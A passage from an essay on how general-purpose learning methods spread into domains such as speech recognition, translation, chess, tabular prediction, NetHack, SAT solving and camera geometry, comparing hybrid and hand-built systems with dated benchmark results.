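Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician leading a human project to formalise the theorem, compiled the proof and confirmed that it checks. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof adds essentially nothing to mathematics, because it follows published arguments from the 1990s. It also covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and relies on an earlier formal proof by people for smaller ones. The speed impressed him. His own project had £1 million and five years for the more limited goal of reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s, though it also had to improve Lean's library and explain the modern proof to readers.

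Anthropic then removed the specialised coordination platform. In a second run, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved the theorem in 28.7 hours, using ordinary programming tools and a shared database, with no researcher steering them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they used a third as many output tokens as in the first run and produced a proof a seventh as long, at a little under two million lines. The agents started with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The result is good evidence that the platform had become unnecessary, but weaker evidence about how the agents would perform without a plan.

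### What each domain kept

Of the three fields, weather forecasting came closest to catching up in one step. Neural networks went from near parity with conventional forecasts to a lead within 2022, although forecasting centres took more than two more years to put them into service. Weather forecasting is also the clearest example of a lagging domain, because the means had been available for some time before anyone used them well. Keisler trained his network on a single graphics processor, using public data and a type of network already common elsewhere.

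Protein structure prediction took four years to get from Xu's networks to AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind contributed two distinct steps. The delay was only partly due to a failure to borrow general-purpose methods. The evolutionary method had to mature first, and AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 to a few simple ideas and the other half to sophisticated engineering of the network.

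Catching up took about as long in theorem proving, as measured on miniF2F, but the winning systems there kept the most domain knowledge of the three fields. Lean's hand-written checker verifies every proof, and most proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people built over years. AlphaFold 2 kept the evolutionary alignments and built the geometry of the protein chain into its network. GraphCast kept almost no domain knowledge in its program, but a physical weather model helped produce all of its training data.

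## Systems that combine learned and hand-built parts

A general-purpose method often enters a domain as a replacement for one part of an existing program. AlphaGo put neural networks inside a tree search that Go programmers had already developed, and R-CNN classified regions that a hand-built program had proposed. Hybrid systems like these make a new method easier to try because the other parts already work. A team can also run the old and new versions side by side and measure how much the new part helps. A complete replacement has to match the whole old system before it shows any gain.

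The drawback is that the learned part must exchange information with the hand-built parts in the form they were designed to use. If a chess program's search uses one number per position, a network that evaluates positions for it can supply only that number, whatever else it might have learned.

### Speech recognition

Around 2010, most speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model (HMM) with Gaussian mixtures. The program cut a recording into short frames, usually a hundred a second, and described each frame by a list of numbers that specialists had designed. The HMM represented every word as a chain of short sound states, with a probability for each move from one state to the next. For each state s, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves) gave p(o | s), the likelihood of frame o given that state. The program then used the HMM and a separate language model to search for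 the words that best fitted the recording.

A neural network that classifies frames produces the reverse probability, p(s | o), the chance of each state given the frame. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(o | s) = p(s | o) × p(o) ÷ p(s)

Because p(o) is the same for every state, the program drops it without affecting which words it chooses. That leaves p(s | o) ÷ p(s), called a scaled likelihood, which *Exploring Gaussian mixture model framework for speaker adaptation* (2020) gives in logarithms as log p(s | o) − log p(s). Programmers estimate p(s) by counting how often each state occurs in the training data, according to *Information Theoretic Analysis of DNN-HMM Acoustic Modeling* (2017).

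Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a state that covers 30 percent of the training frames, and 0.3 to a state that covers 5 percent. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the frames gives scaled likelihoods of 2 and 6, so the frame is stronger evidence for the rarer state. Without the division, the program would count the common state's frequency twice, because the HMM and the language model already account for it.

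The idea was more than 20 years old when *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* appeared in 2014. Dong Yu of Microsoft told Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, that Gaussian mixtures had pulled ahead of the early networks once researchers found a better way to train the mixtures. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, add that the hardware and algorithms of the time could not train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Networks were then mainly used to supply extra features to the Gaussian mixtures, an even smaller role than the one they later took over.

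In 2010, Yu's group and George Dahl, an intern from the University of Toronto, tried again with a deeper network and graphics processors. Earlier deep networks had classified frames of audio into a few dozen phonemes. Yu and his colleagues used thousands of senones, the finer units of the existing recognisers, and cut errors in voice search by 16 percent. Part of the improvement came from using senones, which fitted the network more closely to the old design.

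A larger gain followed on recorded telephone calls, where Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the share of wrong words from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a third fewer errors. They also reported error reductions of 22 to 28 percent on four other tasks. Both systems in the main comparison had learned from about 300 hours of speech, but a Gaussian-mixture system trained on about 2,000 hours scored 18.6 percent, so the network's advantage on this test was mostly that it needed far less data. The gains also varied between domains, with networks cutting errors by about 7 percent on broadcast news and 9 percent on YouTube videos.

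The network also depended on the Gaussian mixtures it replaced. Hinton and colleagues explain that a Gaussian-mixture system labeled every training frame with a state by matching each recording to its known transcript. Other hand-built parts soon became redundant. In *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) tested adjustments that specialists had devised for Gaussian mixtures, including one that corrects for the length of a speaker's vocal tract, and found that the network had already learned to do much of this by itself.

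Hybrid recognisers kept improving for years. In October 2016, one from Microsoft made slightly fewer errors on telephone calls than professional transcribers. By then researchers were also working on *end-to-end* models, in which a single network turns sound into letters. These need no HMM states or pronunciation dictionary, and training adjusts every weight to improve the final transcript. At first they were much worse than hybrids. In 2015, Google's end-to-end model Listen, Attend and Spell got 14.1 percent of words wrong in voice search, or 10.3 percent with a language model added, while Google's hybrid got 8.0 percent wrong. At the end of 2017, an improved version got 5.6 percent wrong on a similar task, against 6.7 percent for the best hybrid. Google put an end-to-end recogniser on its phones in 2019.

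### Machine translation

The leading translation programs of the early 2010s were phrase-based. They learned a table of matching phrases from translated documents, assembled candidate translations from it, and ranked them with a formula of this kind:

score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + λ₃h₃ + …

Each h measures one property of the candidate, such as how often its phrases occur as translations of the original or how fluent it sounds, and each λ is a weight. This design made it easy to add a neural network as one more term. If the network was useless, tuning would set its weight near zero, so adding it would do little harm.

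Researchers had already used neural language models this way for several years when Jacob Devlin and colleagues at BBN built a stronger version in 2014. Their network predicted each word of the translation from the three words before it and a window of eleven words in the original. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. In Arabic-to-English translation, the network added 3.0 points to a strong system that already contained a neural language model, and 6.3 points to a simpler one.

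The phrase-based search severely restricted the network. The search compared huge numbers of unfinished translations, so the network could not use the rest of the sentence it was helping to write. The network also had to be extremely fast, and Devlin's team needed shortcuts that made it about 10,000 times faster.

Later in 2014, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained a recurrent network to translate whole sentences from English to French without a phrase table. It scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. When they used the same network to re-rank the baseline's 1,000 best candidate translations, the score rose to 36.5, so the hybrid still outscored the network alone. The best system on that test scored 37.0.

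That changed within two years. Sutskever's network had to compress the entire original sentence into one list of numbers. Attention, which another group introduced in 2014, removed this bottleneck by letting the network draw on each original word as needed. In the 2016 WMT contest, human judges ranked the University of Edinburgh's neural systems best or joint best in seven of the eight translation directions it entered, among systems restricted to the contest's own training data. That September, Google reported that its neural system had closed between 58 and 87 percent of the gap between its phrase-based system and human translators, based on human ratings in six translation directions.

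The jump was modest compared with earlier progress. On one English-to-German test set, Edinburgh's best older system improved from 20.3 BLEU in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015, or 0.85 points a year. Its neural system scored 24.7 in 2016. At the earlier rate, that 2.7-point gain would have taken 3.2 years instead of one, so the neural system was a little over two years ahead of the trend. Human ratings might show a jump of a different size, since BLEU only counts matching words and phrases.

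### Chess before NNUE

In chess, a complete replacement for the hand-built systems came first, and a hybrid later overtook it. Stockfish, a volunteer-maintained open-source program, used alpha–beta search with a hand-written evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the function as a weighted sum of features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety.

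DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced hand-built evaluation with a large network trained by self-play, which also suggested moves, and replaced alpha–beta search with Monte Carlo tree search. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

That score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory for the hardware it ran on and had to spend exactly a minute on each move. DeepMind played 1,000 more games on fairer terms in 2018. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points.

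The hand-built program soon made up the difference. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still used a hand-written evaluation, and the Stockfish team rated it 150 Elo points above the 2016 version that had lost to AlphaZero. At that rate, roughly 47 points a year, AlphaZero's lead equaled one or two years of ordinary progress. This fits AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which shows no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018 and only one notable smaller jump, in 2008.

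Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero's design, beat Stockfish in the final of a major tournament, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish regained the title that summer, just before it adopted a neural network.

### How NNUE works

Yu Nasu invented NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") in 2018 for programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced the hand-written evaluation with NNUE and left the alpha–beta search unchanged.

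A network the size of AlphaZero's would have made the search very slow. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (cp4space, 2021) describes the design that NNUE uses to avoid this. The input is two lists, one for each king, and each list has 41,024 zeros and ones. Each entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers, and three small layers turn these into one score. Nearly all of the 10.5 million weights are in the first layer.

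At most 30 entries in a list are ones, because a chessboard holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each one adds a column of 256 weights to the layer's output. An ordinary move changes just two entries, so the program can correct the previous output without calculating it again:

new output = old output − column for the piece on its old square + column for the piece on its new square

A capture also subtracts the column for the captured piece. Here is a move from g1 to f3 with three numbers in place of 256:

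| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old output | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| Subtract: my knight on g1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Add: my knight on f3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| New output | 7 | −1 | 4 |

The saving is largest in a search, where each position differs from the one before by a single move. When a king moves, however, all the ones in that king's list move to different entries, because every entry refers to the king's square. The program then has to add up the columns from scratch.

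As in speech recognition, developers used the old program to train the new part. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network learned to predict the score that classic Stockfish would reach after a moderately deep search. A single evaluation by the network therefore gave some of the benefit of looking several moves ahead.

Even with the incremental update, NNUE halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million to 50 million positions a second, but it evaluated positions well enough to more than make up for this. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 fast games, with a margin of error of 2.1. With more time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89.5 points over 40,000 games. This was a cleaner test than most changes of method in AI have had, because the developers could switch the network on and off and leave everything else alone.

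### After the swap

Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with a neural network, was about 130 points stronger than version 11. At 47 points a year, that gain would have taken 2.8 years. It took about eight months, which put Stockfish about two years ahead of that pace.

Stockfish improved further as the developers refined the network and adapted the search to it. Stockfish 13 added at least 35 points. When the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Only a little over a third of that advantage came from the original swap. The 250 points somewhat overstate the network's own contribution, because the developers had spent three years tuning the search for the network rather than the old evaluation.

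Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation until 2023 because it was fast. A patch described in *Stockfish NNUE* used the network when material was roughly equal and the old function otherwise, which gained about 20 points. The Stockfish team later used a second, smaller network to judge easy positions.

The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026, and the Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. The small network has been retired, so all evaluation now comes from one NNUE network, but people still design some of its inputs. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The search is still alpha–beta with many hand-written rules for skipping unpromising moves.

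Stockfish's main rival, Leela, has also become more specialised. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that replaced Leela's convolutional network and added over 100 Elo points. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to how chess pieces move. In a test with small models, this adjustment added 83 Elo points compared with a standard way of encoding position. Leela won three TCEC cup and Swiss tournaments with such networks in 2023 and 2024, each time ahead of Stockfish.

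Stockfish has nevertheless won every main TCEC final since mid-2020, and it beat Leela in the final of the TCEC Cup in November 2026. The runner-up in the 2026 main event was Reckless, another program that combines a small network with alpha–beta search. Stockfish's success depends partly on Leela, though, because its developers train its fast, specialised network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a slower, more general Leela network.

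### Does a hybrid stage divide a jump?

In speech recognition, the gain came in two steps. Neural networks inside hidden Markov model systems cut errors by up to a third around 2011, and end-to-end models cut them by another 16 percent in 2017. The figures come from different tests, but combined they would make a single reduction of up to about 44 percent. Splitting a gain this way affects how many discontinuities a historian counts. An advance worth twelve years of progress exceeds the ten-year threshold, but neither step would exceed it if the same progress came as two six-year advances several years apart.

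Without hybrids, end-to-end models would have competed with Gaussian mixtures and would probably have overtaken them before 2017, by a smaller margin than the two steps combined. The hybrids brought the first gain forward and raised the standard that a complete replacement had to meet.

In translation, the hybrid stage was too short to make the gains much more gradual. Only two years separate Devlin's network from Edinburgh's contest results. In chess, the fully learned system came first, and the hybrid that followed has lasted more than six years with no sign of being replaced.

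What the hand-built part does seems to be the best predictor of whether a fully learned system will replace a hybrid. An HMM assumes that a frame depends only on the current state, which is false for real speech. A phrase table breaks a sentence into pieces that are translated with little regard for the rest. Both simplifications were useful but lost information, and a network with enough data could do better without them. R-CNN's region proposals were similar, and detectors soon dropped them too. Chess search, by contrast, applies the exact rules of the game, so every position it examines could really occur. Its rules for skipping moves are only approximate, but developers can test each one over thousands of games. Lean's proof checker is also exact, and it has stayed in use through every improvement in the language models that write the proofs.

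Computing and memory requirements also affect whether learned parts replace hand-built ones. Alpha–beta search works well with an evaluation that runs quickly on ordinary processors. With a much larger network, the search would examine millions fewer positions every second, and the network would have to be accurate enough to compensate. In speech recognition, memory requirements favoured replacing the hybrid system. Google's end-to-end model of 2017 took up 0.4 gigabytes, while the hybrid, with its dictionary and language model, needed 7.2, far too much for a phone.

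## Domains where hand-built systems held their lead

In nearly every domain described so far, a general-purpose method eventually won. Those successes don't show how often such methods fail, because they don't include a count of all the domains researchers tried. This section covers four well-known domains where serious attempts with general-purpose methods fell short: prediction from tables of data, the computer game NetHack, solvers for logic and scheduling problems, and the reconstruction of camera positions from photographs. These four are not a random sample, so they don't provide a failure rate either.

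In 2022, the established methods led in all four domains. By late 2026, pretrained networks had overtaken them on small and medium-sized tables and on small sets of photographs, more than ten years after AlexNet. In NetHack, language models are improving but have probably not caught up with a rule-based program from 2021. Logic and scheduling solvers still lead, and neural networks are only a small part of them.

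### Tables of data

A table of patient records or bank transactions has one row per case and one column per measurement, and the usual task is to predict one column from the others. For about two decades, the strongest method was gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions about single columns, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres, and ends with a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, and fits each one to the errors that the earlier ones left:

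new prediction = old prediction + η × output of the new tree

The learning rate η keeps each step small. Suppose four flats cost 100, 120, 200 and 220 thousand euros, and the program starts by predicting the mean, 160, for all of them. The errors are −60, −40, 40 and 60. A tree that separates the two small flats from the two large ones outputs the average error in each group, −50 and 50. With η = 0.1, the predictions become 155 and 165, and the program fits the next tree to the remaining errors.

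Tabular data is an imperfect example of a hand-built lead, because boosted trees are themselves a general-purpose method. The hand-built part is mostly the extra columns that analysts often compute, such as a customer's average spending over the past month. Still, tabular data is the best-documented case of deep learning failing to take over.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree-based methods with four neural networks on 45 datasets, with most training sets cut to 10,000 rows. The researchers tried about 400 combinations of settings per dataset, because earlier papers had often tuned their own network more carefully than its rivals. The tree-based methods performed better at every tuning budget.

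The team then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed out sudden changes in the values to be predicted, the trees got much worse and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had not been learning those sudden changes in the first place. Adding useless columns hurt simple networks more than trees. The most convincing test mixed the columns together by a random rotation. Rotating age and weight, for instance, might replace them with these two columns:

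0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight

0.8 × weight − 0.6 × age

Rotating the data mixes the columns without losing information, but a condition like "older than 50" then depends on several columns, and a tree needs many splits to approximate it. After rotation, the neural networks beat the trees, so much of the trees' advantage came from a built-in assumption that individual columns are meaningful.

A network could learn that assumption from enough tables, but tables have little in common. The third column may be blood pressure in one and a price in another, so researchers had no counterpart to the books and Wikipedia articles that BERT learned from. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, got around this by making the tables up. Their transformer, TabPFN, learns as follows:

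1. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, in which some quantities determine others through random functions, with noise added.
2. It takes some of these quantities as columns, chooses one to be predicted, and generates a table.
3. It hides the chosen value in some of the rows, and the transformer predicts those values from the rest of the table.
4. After about 100 million artificial tables, the weights stay fixed. The transformer then takes in a whole real table, labelled and unlabelled rows together, and predicts the missing values in one pass.

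On classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst 0, tuned TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, 0.822. People still supplied knowledge about tables by building it into the program that generates the artificial tables TabPFN trains on.

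Part of the trees' earlier lead had come from how researchers ran the comparisons. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost came first. When each model could average the predictions from several of its settings, three others passed CatBoost, two of them neural networks trained from scratch on each table. Grinsztajn and colleagues had not allowed such averaging. The two networks were also newer designs, so the trees' true lead in 2022 is hard to estimate.

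Table size is now the main limit on pretrained models. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that pretrained models were clearly best on half of them and level with the best rival on another fifth. Boosted trees and networks trained from scratch stayed ahead on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on grouped data, where a model must make predictions for groups absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes the pretrained model TabPFN, so these unfavourable results are more credible.

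The company's own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), however, puts the model ahead of boosted trees tuned for eight hours, using an in-house benchmark with tables of up to a million rows. *Beyond IID* tested the same model, which fell far behind on the paper's large public datasets.

Progress since then has been quick. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a TabArena rating of 1866 Elo for the September version, up from 1631 for the May version. In November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best tuned trees and trained-from-scratch networks were over 300 points behind all three sizes of its pretrained model, which means an expected score below 16 percent against any of them. The largest model also came first overall on the 142 datasets of *Beyond IID*, but its worst ranks there were again on grouped data and on tables above 100,000 rows. It was trained on artificial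 tables of at most 60,000 rows, so this weakness may not last.

A high average rank does not guarantee an advantage for every user. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that established methods performed as well as the foundation models.

### NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player descends through about 50 randomly generated levels, retrieves an amulet and carries it back to the surface. A win can take more than 100,000 steps, and a single death ends the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest open to both rule-based and learned programs. Each final entry played 4,096 games with a rotating set of characters. No program won the game, so the median score decided the ranking.

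Rule-based programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. Even that entry was a hybrid that used hand-written rules for everything except fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a gap of more than four times, perhaps because it excludes the hybrid.

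AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt each other. It explores until it sees a monster, then switches to combat, and to emergency healing if it is close to death. In combat it scores 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and takes the highest-scoring one. It prays when it faints from hunger, but no more than once every 500 turns.

The contest's organisers attribute the result to how easily people could write such plans down. NetHack players have compiled long guides, and a programmer can turn a paragraph of advice into a rule. A learned agent had to discover the same plan from changes in its score, by working out which of thousands of earlier keystrokes had helped. Even throwing a dagger takes three keystrokes. The organisers gave the neural teams working programs to build on, while the rule-based teams started from nothing, so unequal support does not explain the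 gap.

The winning programs were still poor players. A score of 5,300 is a little above beginner level, and winning games average about 7 million. BotHack, an earlier rule-based program, did win the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) notes that it relied mostly on an exploit that newer versions of the game have removed.

Imitating the winner, AutoAscend, did not close the gap either. Piterbarg and her colleagues recorded many of its games and trained neural networks to imitate them. Their best agent scored 127 percent more than earlier neural agents trained only on recorded games, but they found that scaling up alone would not bring such agents level with the best rule-based ones.

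Language models did badly at first. BALROG measures progress through the game in the *NetHack Learning Environment* as a percentage, based on the dungeon and experience levels reached. In its early results, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached 1.57 percent. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave language models a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting the nearest monster. GPT-5 reached 4.6 percent with the skills and 1.8 percent with single keystrokes. Across 14 models, the skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost of a game from $4.35 to $0.59. This setup is close to AutoAscend's design, with a language model choosing between the strategies, but the average score was only 318.

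Some models can now write such skills themselves. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, let models play ten games at a time, study the records, and save tools and notes for the next ten. The weights never changed. These are approximate mean scores over the first three and the last five of 41 rounds:

| Model | First rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
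| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

AutoAscend is probably still ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at NetHack, even though its reported score is lower. AutoAscend's 5,300 is a median, while Claude's 6,000 is a mean, and in NetHack a few excellent games pull the mean far above the median. One in 20 of AutoAscend's games as a Valkyrie, an easy character, scored above 30,000, and those games alone add at least 1,500 points to its mean for that character. Testing both on the same games could cheaply confirm which is better.

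### Logic and scheduling solvers

A SAT solver decides whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. The leading programs guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and, when they reach a contradiction, add a clause that prevents them from repeating it.

Suppose the solver has guessed that w, x and y are all true, and its list includes the clauses "not x, or not y, or z" and "not x, or not y, or not z". The first clause forces z to be true, and the second forces it to be false. The solver traces the contradiction to x and y and adds a new clause, "not x, or not y", which keeps it from ever trying that pair again, whatever the value of w.

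A branching rule chooses which variable to guess next. A classic hand-written rule picks the variable with the highest score, which rises when the variable takes part in a contradiction and fades over time. This requires almost no computation.

Integer-programming solvers work in a similar way on problems such as airline schedules, where some quantities must be whole numbers. The solver first ignores that requirement. If the best answer then uses 2.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 aircraft and another with at least 3.

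Specialists have steadily improved SAT and integer programming solvers for decades. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old solvers on new computers with new solvers on old computers. They found that 20 years of better algorithms had helped at least as much as 20 years of better hardware. For integer programming, Thorsten Koch and colleagues estimated in 2022 that algorithms had become about 50 times faster since 2001 and hardware about 20 times faster. A factor of 50 over two decades is about 22 percent a year, so any learned replacement has had to catch up with solvers that were still improving.

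The first neural SAT solvers were far behind hand-built ones. NeuroSAT, a network from 2018, trained on problems with at most 40 variables, while industrial problems can have millions. "Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision", the paper that introduced NeuroSAT, reported that it could not compete with existing solvers.

Using a network only for branching is more practical, but networks are slow. If a solver spends 0.1 milliseconds on each guess and a network takes 10 milliseconds to recommend one, the network has to cut the number of guesses by a factor of about 100 to break even. NeuroCore, a 2019 system by Daniel Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner, avoided this by consulting its network only occasionally to reset the variables' scores. With NeuroCore, the solver MiniSat solved 10 percent more of the 2018 competition problems within the time limit.

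Winning SAT solvers did use a much simpler form of learning. The main-track winners in 2016 and 2021 used rules from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which also underlies the UCT formula in Go. These rules keep running averages of what has worked on the current problem, which a processor can update almost instantly.

In integer programming, Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a network in 2019 to imitate an accurate but very slow branching rule. The network beat the default rule of SCIP, a leading academic solver, on large problems of the types it had trained on. But it ran on a graphics processor, and solvers normally run on CPUs. In 2020, Prateek Gupta and colleagues found that the network was no longer competitive without a graphics processor. They then built a hybrid that used the large network once at the start and a small one after that, which cut solving time by up to 26 percent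 compared with the best alternatives on CPUs.

Since 2025, researchers have tried having language models rewrite SAT solvers' code. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) applies this to the rules inside an existing solver, while *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) lets agents change the whole program. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition, repeatedly planned and coded changes, and kept the versions that passed correctness checks and did well on the 2024 problems. The resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition, even though the agents had never used the 2025 problems as feedback. They are still conventional solvers, though, and contain decades of specialists' ideas.

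A theoretical breakthrough in October 2026 probably has not changed practical solving yet. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the version with three variables per clause, needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) discusses the proof by OpenAI's AI that it does not. Anthropic published its own refutation, found by an internal Claude model, as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables, n. This guarantee covers even the hardest problems as n becomes very large, but the running time can still be impractical. If the number of steps were 2 to the power n ÷ log₂ n, for example, a problem with a million variables could take about 2^50,000 steps. Existing solvers finish many industrial problems of that size by exploiting their structure, which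 is not part of a worst-case guarantee. The ideas in the proofs could still lead to better solvers, but that would take engineering and tests on real problems.

### Camera geometry

Given several photographs of a building, a structure-from-motion program works out where each camera stood and the building's three-dimensional shape. The hand-built method has four steps:

1. It finds distinctive points in each photograph, often with SIFT, and matches them between photographs.
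2. It estimates the cameras' relative positions from the matches and discards matches that do not fit.
3. It locates each point in space by finding where the lines of sight from different cameras meet.
4. It adjusts all the cameras and points together to reduce the total squared distance between where each point should appear and where it does appear. This step is called bundle adjustment.

If the current estimate puts a window corner at pixel (400, 300) and the photograph shows it at (403, 304), that point contributes 3² + 4² = 25 to the total.

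PoseNet, a convolutional network from 2015, predicted a camera's position directly from one photograph of a known place, with a typical error of about 2 metres outdoors. In 2019 Torsten Sattler and colleagues showed that networks of this type behaved more like a search for the most similar training photograph than like a geometry program. None of them consistently beat a simple hand-built program that performed such a search. Networks that replaced only SIFT had mixed results. In a 2017 comparison, Johannes Schönberger and colleagues found that advanced hand-designed features performed as well as learned ones or better for full reconstruction.

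These comparisons were correct when they appeared, but they tested early designs. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a large transformer on a huge collection of scenes with known geometry. The model takes one to hundreds of photographs and predicts camera parameters, distances and three-dimensional points in under a second, often more accurately than optimisation-based methods. This result came 13 years after AlexNet, more than twice the five-year delay in optical flow.

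VGGT scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera position on a collection of house-tour videos, with ten frames per scene, while COLMAP, a leading hand-built program, scored 45.2 even with learned features. The test favours networks somewhat, because ten scattered frames give the hand-built method few points to match, and the measure gives partial credit for errors of up to 30 degrees. Bundle adjustment was still useful, raising the score to 93.5 in under two seconds when applied to VGGT's output.

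Large scenes are harder for the network because its attention layers compare every photograph with every other, whereas hand-built programs can reconstruct city landmarks from thousands of tourist photographs. VGGT-Long, one of several extensions, cuts a kilometre-long video into chunks, processes each one, and aligns the results. By May 2026, the network had a successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), and *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (2026) had combined fast networks with the hand-built method. Fast networks have overtaken the hand-built method on small sets of images, but its last step is still used for precise measurement.

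### Why the leads lasted

Four common explanations for why hand-built systems kept their lead are a shortage of data, sparse rewards, the need for exact answers, and the speed of hand-built code, but none of them fits all four domains.

| Explanation | Tables | NetHack | Solvers | Camera geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Sparse reward | No | Partly | No | No |
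| Need for exactness | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cheap hand-built speed | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Pretrained networks first beat tree-based methods on small tables, and trees have kept their lead longest on tables with many rows, so the small size of most tables does not explain why networks lagged. Developers instead lacked a shared collection of tables to pretrain on. In NetHack, a learned agent can generate as many games as its developers have the compute to run, so lack of data cannot have been the main obstacle. Developers can also generate unlimited random SAT problems, though realistic industrial ones are scarcer. Camera geometry did need more labelled scenes, and hand-built programs produced some of those labels, much as a physical model produced GraphCast's training data.

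The long delay between a decision and its consequences seems to explain better than sparse reward why trained agents lost the NetHack contest to hand-built programs. Sparse reward means an agent seldom learns whether it has done well, and wins at NetHack are so rare that an agent could train for years without one. But the contest ranked programs by points, which accumulate throughout the game, and agents trained on points still lost.

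The need for exactness explains why bundle adjustment has survived, but it explains only part of why SAT solvers are still hand-built. A solver must derive the consequences of each guess exactly, but a bad guess only slows the search and can't make the answer wrong, so a network could safely choose the guesses.

Speed explains the solvers' lead best, and Gupta and colleagues tested this almost directly by removing the graphics processor. The explanation works poorly in other domains. VGGT is faster than the programs it beat. TabPFN is ready in seconds, while tuned trees take hours to prepare, although TabPFN then makes predictions more slowly.

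Language models that write code avoid the speed problem of running a network inside the solver at every guess. They rewrite the solver beforehand, so the finished program runs as fast as one written by a person. Claude Opus 5.5's NetHack tools are a similar case. If this approach keeps improving, people may stop writing the fastest solvers, but the programs may still look hand-built for a long time afterward.

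## How long methods take to spread between domains

Neural networks overtook hand-built object detectors one year after AlexNet, but they needed 13 years to do the same in camera geometry. Delays like these are easier to compare if a method's history is split into three intervals:

- *Incubation* is the time from a method's invention to its first clear success.
- *Transfer* is the time from that success to the method's first win in another given domain.
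- *Uptake* is the time from that win to general use there.

### Eighteen wins and their dates

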